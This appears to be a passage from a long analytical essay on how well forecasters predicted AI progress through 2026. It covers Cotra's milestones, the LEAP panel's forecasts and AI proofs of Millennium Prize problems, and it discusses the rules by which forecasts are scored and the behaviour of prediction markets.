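| Area | 80% likely | By August | 20% likely | By August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
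| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Reached | Match a top player after 50 hours of *Slay the Spire 2* | Not reached |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Not reached |
| Video | A coherent four-minute film | Close | A ten-minute film of festival standard | Not reached |
| Designing games | A passable two-hour visual novel | Probably reached | A ten-hour text game as good as a classic | Not reached |
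| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad | Reached | Write a paper fit for a leading journal | Ambiguous |

It was unclear whether AI had met the journal paper forecast, because AI systems had proved new results but might not have been able to explain them well enough for a journal. Cotra thought the forecast had been "beaten in spirit". Overall, she judged that AI was reaching her milestones 30–50% faster than she had expected, with mathematics furthest ahead.

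The count of milestones doesn't clearly show this. If each milestone had a constant chance of arriving from week to week, one forecast at 80% would have a 62% chance of arriving by mid-August, and one forecast at 20% would have a 12–13% chance. Across all ten milestones, that gives about 3.7 expected arrivals. Cotra counted two definite arrivals, one probable and one arguable, which is close to schedule. Her judgement rests more on how far some results exceeded the milestones, as when several AI systems got perfect scores at the Olympiad.

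Cotra also warns that she chose milestones that were easy to specify, and that such tasks tend to be easier for AI. She had two AI models, Claude Fable and OpenAI's Sol, do much of the grading, and they disagreed about the birthday party. However, people she respects had told her in January that the forecasts were too bold.

The LEAP panel of experts and superforecasters also underestimated progress on a benchmark. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

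One five-year forecast came true within weeks, so it failed under the question's rules, which count the best published score. The underlying jump in ability may have been smaller than the score suggests. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five. A model that could solve 20% of such problems in the long run would still get five or more out of 15 about one time in six.

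Panellists were asked to look ahead again between 20 April and 11 May 2026.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts and 3.5 hours from superforecasters for the longest time horizon at an 80% success rate by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos, so most of the rise the panel expected over eight months had happened before the survey closed.

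The median expert also gave even odds that the 80% horizon would reach eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. Going from 3.1 hours to eight takes 1.4 doublings. If this horizon doubles every three to five months, as the 50% horizon has, that will take four to seven months, so the panel was in effect forecasting a sharp slowdown.

Panellists now expect somewhat larger effects from AI. They rated its likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 7 means a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 means a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who answered in both 2025 and 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Nobody can score these answers until 2040. The superforecasters, who had been further off on AI in the 2022 tournament, raised their average about twice as much as the experts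 did.

### How much the misses prove

On each of the tournament's four AI questions, the experts gave the actual outcome between 2.2 and 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the questions were independent, those ratios would multiply to about 65, which would be strong evidence that the experts understand AI better.

The four results weren't independent, because all of them depended largely on how fast language models improved. A forecaster who got that wrong in 2022 would get all four wrong. If that alone decided the results, the four are worth little more than one, and the evidence favours the experts by a factor of perhaps three. The true factor is somewhere between three and 65, probably nearer three. The general finding that people underestimate AI has the same weakness, since the dozens of benchmarks that forecasters have misjudged since 2022 may amount to only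 a few separate surprises.

The choice of questions matters as much. Organisers need questions that resolve soon and that anyone can check, so they favour benchmarks, where AI has also improved fastest. Forecasts on Cotra's wedding question and the AI Digest question about public concern erred in the opposite direction, but few surveys include many questions like these. A forecaster who responds to the record by moving every date earlier would therefore apply a lesson from benchmarks to areas where it may not hold.

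So far, short-run accuracy has not shown whose long-run views to trust, although the tournament was run in the hope that it would. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of catastrophic risk by 2100. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 made bolder benchmark forecasts than the rest but were about equally accurate.

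One reason is that people with opposite views of the distant future often expect the same things next year. If those who fear a catastrophe and those who don't both give an event a 60% chance, the outcome can't favour either side, so a useful question is one on which their forecasts differ.

The tournament has at least one such question due in 2030: whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he has, the result will favour the experts by nine to one, but if he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91 and do little to settle the disagreement.

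## Mathematics, a capability forecast without a market

In the autumn of 2026, AI systems proved some of the most famous open conjectures in mathematics. Almost nobody pays for such proofs, so nobody could have predicted them from sales figures. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knew of no direct practical use for any of the hundreds of results that OpenAI released that October. The *Open Letter about the Mathathon*, in which mathematicians objected to a contest at Caltech, complains that AI companies spend money on this work to gain prestige. It notes that Anthropic and OpenAI were giving the contestants $2 million in AI credits.

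### From school problems to research problems

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, published forecasts he had commissioned of AI performance on MATH, a benchmark of 12,500 problems from school mathematics contests. The best model at the time scored 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by the end of June 2022 and 52% by mid-2025. Google's Minerva scored 50.3% in the last days of June 2022.

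Google trained Minerva on scientific papers and mathematical web pages, had it write out its working, and took the most common of its many answers to each problem. Earlier scores were a poor guide to Minerva's because they came from models that used these methods much less. Participants in the 2022 tournament again underestimated progress on the benchmark.

| Date | Result | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
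| June 2022 | Minerva scores 50.3% on MATH | School problems with known answers |
| July 2024 | Google DeepMind's systems score 28 out of 42 at the Mathematical Olympiad, one point below gold | People translated the problems into a formal language, and some solutions took days |
| November 2024 | Leading models solve under 2% of FrontierMath | Nearly every problem still too hard |
| July 2025 | OpenAI and Google DeepMind reach gold standard with 35 out of 42 | Problems that gifted students can solve in an afternoon |
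| End of 2025 | Best FrontierMath score is about 41% | Problems whose authors already know the answer |

The score rose between the two Olympiads by only seven points, the value of one problem. The more important change was that in 2025 the systems read the problems in ordinary English and finished within the students' time limit. A forecaster who recorded only the medals would have missed this.

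Extrapolating these scores could show when models would solve all the test questions, but not whether they could prove something that no person had proved. The other methods helped even less. Khanbayov and Kurban's paper counts showed that research on AI reasoning was growing fast in 2025, but not what it would achieve, and disruption theory applies only where there are customers. Forecasters had to use judgement to estimate the probability that AI would solve an open problem.

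### What the LEAP panel expected

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, a private foundation, offered $1 million for solving each of seven famous problems, known as the Millennium Prize Problems. By 2025 mathematicians had solved one, the Poincaré conjecture. In August and September 2025 the LEAP panel estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, another. Help counts as substantial if five specialists would agree that the AI's contribution was original and important, and that people probably couldn't have produced it without AI.

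LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gives the median answers of 277 experts. The table adds the answers of Dan Mayland, the superforecaster who also forecast driverless taxis.

| Deadline | Median expert | Mayland |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 2% |
| 2030 | 20% | 40% |
| 2040 | 60% | 80% |

The superforecasters' median for 2030 was almost the same as the experts', but individuals disagreed far more than the two groups did. A quarter of the experts put the probability for 2030 at 50% or more, and another quarter put it at 10% or less. For 2040, the highest tenth of forecasts were 95% or more, and the lowest tenth were 10% or less. Across all of LEAP's questions, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes roughly half of the variation to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty.

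#### The arguments on each side

Experts with high forecasts often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. Later reports identified it as the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the flow of fluids. These experts also cited the Olympiad medals and FrontierMath, and argued that mathematics suits AI because a computer can check a proof. The usual tool is Lean, a programming language precise enough for software to verify each step of a proof.

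Experts with low forecasts mostly left out Hassabis's statement or dismissed it as corporate talk. One quoted the president of the Clay Institute, who said in June 2025 that AI was very far from saying anything serious about these problems. Others noted that models solved fewer than 10% of the problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier, and that a Millennium problem can take up a whole career. A specialist wrote that AI could get new results from known techniques, but only results that top mathematicians would find very easy. That was probably a fair description of the models available in 2025. The experts disagreed mainly about whether overcoming this limit would take a new design or just later versions of the same kind of model.

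#### Base rates from human mathematicians

Many of the low forecasts also relied on history. Mayland objected to using one problem solved in 25 years as the base rate, because the problems were much older than the prize, about 100 years old on average by his rough estimate. A commenter on Manifold's play-money market *Will at least one of the remaining Millenium Problems be solved* instead counted one solution in 500 years of "cumulative problem time". The table applies each of these rates to the five years from 2026 to 2030, with six problems left.

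| How to count | Rate | Chance of a solution in five years |
|---|---|---|
| Since the prize began | One in 25 years | 18% |
| The commenter's total | One in 500 problem-years | 6% |
| Seven problems, about 100 years each | One in 700 problem-years | 4% |

The first figure is close to the experts' 20%, although some of them may have reached theirs in a different way. All three figures describe people working without much help from AI. They are a reasonable starting point for someone who expects AI to change little, but they can't show how large AI's effect will be.

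Mayland gave the most weight to Hassabis's statement, which meant judging whether to believe Hassabis. He was less sure how to use benchmarks, since Millennium problems need deep thought over long periods. He also considered Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people are often easy for machines, and the reverse. A problem that had defeated mathematicians for a century might not be equally hard for a computer. In his pre-mortem, he concluded that he had more likely underestimated progress than overestimated it. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked why his forecast for 2030 was twice the panel's, he suggested that others had given less weight to Hassabis's statement, or more to the prize rules.

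### What happened in 2026

*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) dates the first major result to 20 May, when OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur between points on a plane. In August, Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills* reported that the mathematician Daniel Litt had conceded a 2025 bet that AI would not write a paper worthy of a prestigious journal.

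Sceptics could still argue that AI might have been solving the famous problems that happened to suit it. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), AI's greatest successes had come from problems posed by one man, Paul Erdős, and mathematicians were studying what made those problems unusual.

#### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes problem is whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, as when a vortex shrinks and spins faster and faster. On 8 September OpenAI published a proof that it can, checked in Lean. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that a week earlier, after hearing rumours that two of the six remaining Millennium Prize problems were already solved, the company had an unreleased model try all six. "We didn't expect it to solve any," said Noam Brown, an OpenAI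 researcher. As many as 10,000 AI agents worked at once for about 88 hours. The computing cost millions of dollars, and OpenAI said it would not claim the $1 million prize.

Hassabis had therefore been right about the problem and only about two months too early, but a rival company solved it. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had also spent nearly a year on closely related problems, using AI tools from both OpenAI and Anthropic. Buckmaster said OpenAI had started only after receiving information about their work. OpenAI replied that nobody there had seen the work before its release, but that it couldn't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models. Whoever deserves the credit, OpenAI had acted on rumours, a weak signal that outsiders could hardly have assessed.

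#### The October release

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% of these problems and solved special cases of another 27%. OpenAI had tried about 4,000 problems, so the model fully solved roughly 6% of them. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. Most results took about three hours of ordinary computing and cost very roughly $100–1,000 each, whereas one famous proof a month earlier had taken 10,000 agents.

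In one manuscript, OpenAI's model made major progress toward proving the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which are the inputs where it equals zero and which determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Mathematicians already knew that for the zeros still in question, a quantity called the real part is between 0 and 1. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that it is always exactly 1/2. The model proved that it is never above 7/8 or, by symmetry, below 1/8. This limits the error in the standard estimate of the number of primes below x to roughly x^(7/8), while the full hypothesis would limit it to roughly x^(1/2). For x = 10^16, these limits are about 10^14 and 10^8, so the new limit is about a million times larger than the one the hypothesis would give.

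Even so, the result astonished specialists. Tim Santens wrote in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that he had thought it "complete science fiction". Leech and colleagues quote the number theorist Frank Calegari as saying that no one had imagined proving it "without also getting RH" (the Riemann hypothesis).

#### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs. Alpöge had suggested how to combine two ideas, and said that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives his timeline, which starts with an OpenAI result from 6 October and ends on 16 November with a proof of a more general version. OpenAI's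 published work had helped a rival company reach a larger result within six weeks.

### A proof exists, but the question stays open

LEAP's question is still open because, under its terms, a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute recognises the solution. The institute requires publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians. It recognised the proof of the Poincaré conjecture about seven years after publication.

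The deadline at the end of 2027 can therefore no longer be met, although AI solved two of the problems in 2026. Mayland put the chance at 2% because he had seen that a solution would have to appear by the end of 2025. His Brier score will be 0.0004, compared with 0.01 for the median expert. On this question, careful reading of the rules earns a better score than foresight about AI. Someone who correctly expected a proof by 2027 and gave it a 60% chance, but overlooked the rules, would score 0.36.

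For the 2030 deadline, forecasters had to estimate and multiply two chances, that a qualifying outlet would publish a solution by the end of 2028 and that the institute would then recognise it in time. The published answers don't give the two estimates separately. The table calculates the first chance from those answers, using three invented values for the second.

| Chance of recognition by 2030, once published | Chance of publication by 2028 implied by the experts' 20% | Implied by Mayland's 40% |
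|---|---|---|
| 90% | 22% | 44% |
| 60% | 33% | 67% |
| 40% | 50% | 100% |

An expert who answered 20% may have thought a proof unlikely, or may have thought it as likely as not but expected the institute to be slow. Some experts said that the rules made both 2027 and 2030 almost impossible, whatever AI could do. Others must have overlooked the wait or read the question loosely, since 10% is far too high for 2027 under the rules. The median therefore combines forecasts of AI, forecasts of the institute's speed, and misreadings of the question.

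The outcome for 2030 now also depends on how long the institution takes to recognize the proof. If a journal takes a year to publish the Navier–Stokes proof, the two-year wait ends in September 2029 and the answer can be yes. If recognition takes seven years, as it did before, it will come in 2033 and the answer will be no.

Other questions set different conditions. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) requires a peer-reviewed paper and an AI that works without help. The Riemann proof probably fails the second condition, because Alpöge guided Claude. Whether the Navier–Stokes result meets it is debatable, since mathematicians at OpenAI directed the agents. Litt's bet ended sooner because a person who could recognise the capability conceded.

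A question about capability could have been whether independent mathematicians would confirm an AI-written Lean proof of a Millennium problem by a given date. They would also need to check that the Lean statement matches the original problem. That question would resolve within days, whereas the institute waits a long time to protect a $1 million prize from mistakes.

### Why the crowd was still at 2035

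The crowd forecast on the Metaculus question about an independent AI barely changed as AI improved. In August 2025 the median date was August 2035. By June 2026, after the Erdős result, the median had moved back four months, to December 2035. The probability of a date before 2030 stayed at about 27%. Only 17 or 18 people forecast on the question.

A separate Metaculus question asked when anyone, human or AI, would resolve the Riemann hypothesis. The table compares its median with other forecasts made before the proof became known.

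| Source | When | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus median | July 2026 | 2040s |
| The mathematician Terence Tao | October 2026 | An AI-assisted proof might come in 2050 |
| LEAP superforecasters | After Navier–Stokes | 10% chance of another Millennium problem solved by the end of 2026 |
| Metaculus median | Days before the proof | 2035 |

Some of the delay came from out-of-date forecasts. Mowshowitz notes that many forecasters don't update their numbers, so the crowd's real expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035. Suppose nine people answered in July with 2030, 2034, 2038, 2041, 2045, 2050, 2056, 2065 and 2080, for a median of 2045. After the October release, the three who said 2034, 2045 and 2065 change their answers to 2028. The median moves only to 2038, although everyone who has considered the new evidence says 2028. Metaculus gives recent answers more weight, which reduces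 this problem but can't help when few people update. A forecaster should check the dates of the individual answers, or ask for the median of those made since the last important result.

A median of 2035 also didn't rule out a proof in 2026. If the chance of a proof were the same every year, a median about eight and a half years away would mean a chance of roughly 8% a year, or 0.9% for the last six weeks of 2026. The crowd's answer was still poor, because the chance was clearly not constant after October.

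AI systems were no better at forecasting this. Mowshowitz describes a forecast in which Claude gave a 0.05% chance of a proof within a 40-day window and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. The proof arrived in time, so the forecast's Brier score is 0.999. A 10% forecast would have given the event 200 times the probability, but its score of 0.81 looks only a little better because the Brier score is not very sensitive to differences between small probabilities. When Claude reviewed its mistake, it decided its biggest error was not considering why someone was asking. A sudden question about an unlikely event with a short deadline is some evidence that the event has already happened.

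#### The jump on P versus NP

After the Riemann proof, traders turned to P versus NP, the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Within about a week, the odds of an answer before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50% on real-money prediction markets.

Going from 5% to 50% multiplies the odds by 19. The proof justifies that increase only if it was 19 times as likely in a world where P versus NP is solved before 2028 as in one where it isn't. That ratio is possible, since almost nobody expected the proof, but it assumes that the two problems test much the same ability, and a method that works for prime numbers may be useless for questions about computation.

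Mowshowitz called the jump an overreaction but argued that 5% had been too low, so part of the rise may have corrected an old mistake. He thought the market's 16% chance of a verified answer before the end of 2026 was too high, and its odds for 2029 and later too low. Traders may also have feared that others had inside information, which wasn't absurd after the rumours about Navier–Stokes. Whatever the cause, the price changed only after the capability was public, so it gave no early warning of the Riemann proof.

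### Could forecasters have read the signals?

The best evidence that they could is the forecasts people recorded before the outcome. Mayland gave 40% for 2030 despite the two-year wait, and a quarter of LEAP's experts gave at least 50%. In July 2025 a small play-money market, *In what year will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?*, stood at 55% for 2025–2029. Hassabis had published a date, and later reports named the problem. The LEAP answers were not selected in hindsight, because the panel's record also includes the low forecasts.

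Some people had also chosen the Riemann hypothesis as a warning milestone. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who said in 2024 that he wouldn't want to meet an AI that could prove the hypothesis. *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Aaronson, 2026) includes the Millennium problems among the signs that many computer scientists would have accepted twenty years ago as a reason to panic. These people had said what a proof would mean but hadn't predicted when one would come.

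The case against is that well-informed people missed it. A week before OpenAI's own researchers solved one of the six problems, they didn't expect to solve any. A month before the Riemann proof, Tao, among the world's leading mathematicians, suggested 2050. Discounting Hassabis's statement was also reasonable, since four of the five loud AI predictions that AI Forecast Ledger had settled were wrong. His company didn't produce the Navier–Stokes proof, so his statement may have been right partly by luck. A commenter on *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) had bet that someone would resolve the hypothesis by the end of 2027, and now felt vindicated. But nobody has counted the commenters who made equally confident bets on other problems and lost.

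Another explanation for the surprise is that the Riemann hypothesis was easier than mathematicians had thought. Alessandro Masullo had drafted a proof of more than 900 pages without AI, though by his own account it was far from ready. If he succeeds, people may have been able to solve the problem without AI. Nate Soares, a researcher who warns about advanced AI, accepted that the problem might have been easier than expected, but replied that much more efficient methods for building AI might then be easier to find than expected too. The October results are harder to explain this way, because hundreds of problems in many fields would all have to have been easier than they looked.

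By September 2025 the public evidence supported a substantial chance that AI would solve some Millennium problem within a few years, but not a forecast that the Riemann hypothesis would be resolved in 2026. Experts who put the chance of AI solving a Millennium problem at 10% or less because of doubts about capability, rather than because of the prize rules, gave too little weight to how fast the test results were changing. A median of 2035 was no longer sensible after 6 October. AI had just proved a partial result that specialists had expected to come only with a proof of the full hypothesis, and at least two companies had models capable of serious research and could build on each other's published work. The night before the announcement, someone at dinner asked Aaronson whether an AI proof was still several years away. He replied that nobody should be sure of such things any more, which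 was about as much as the public evidence justified.
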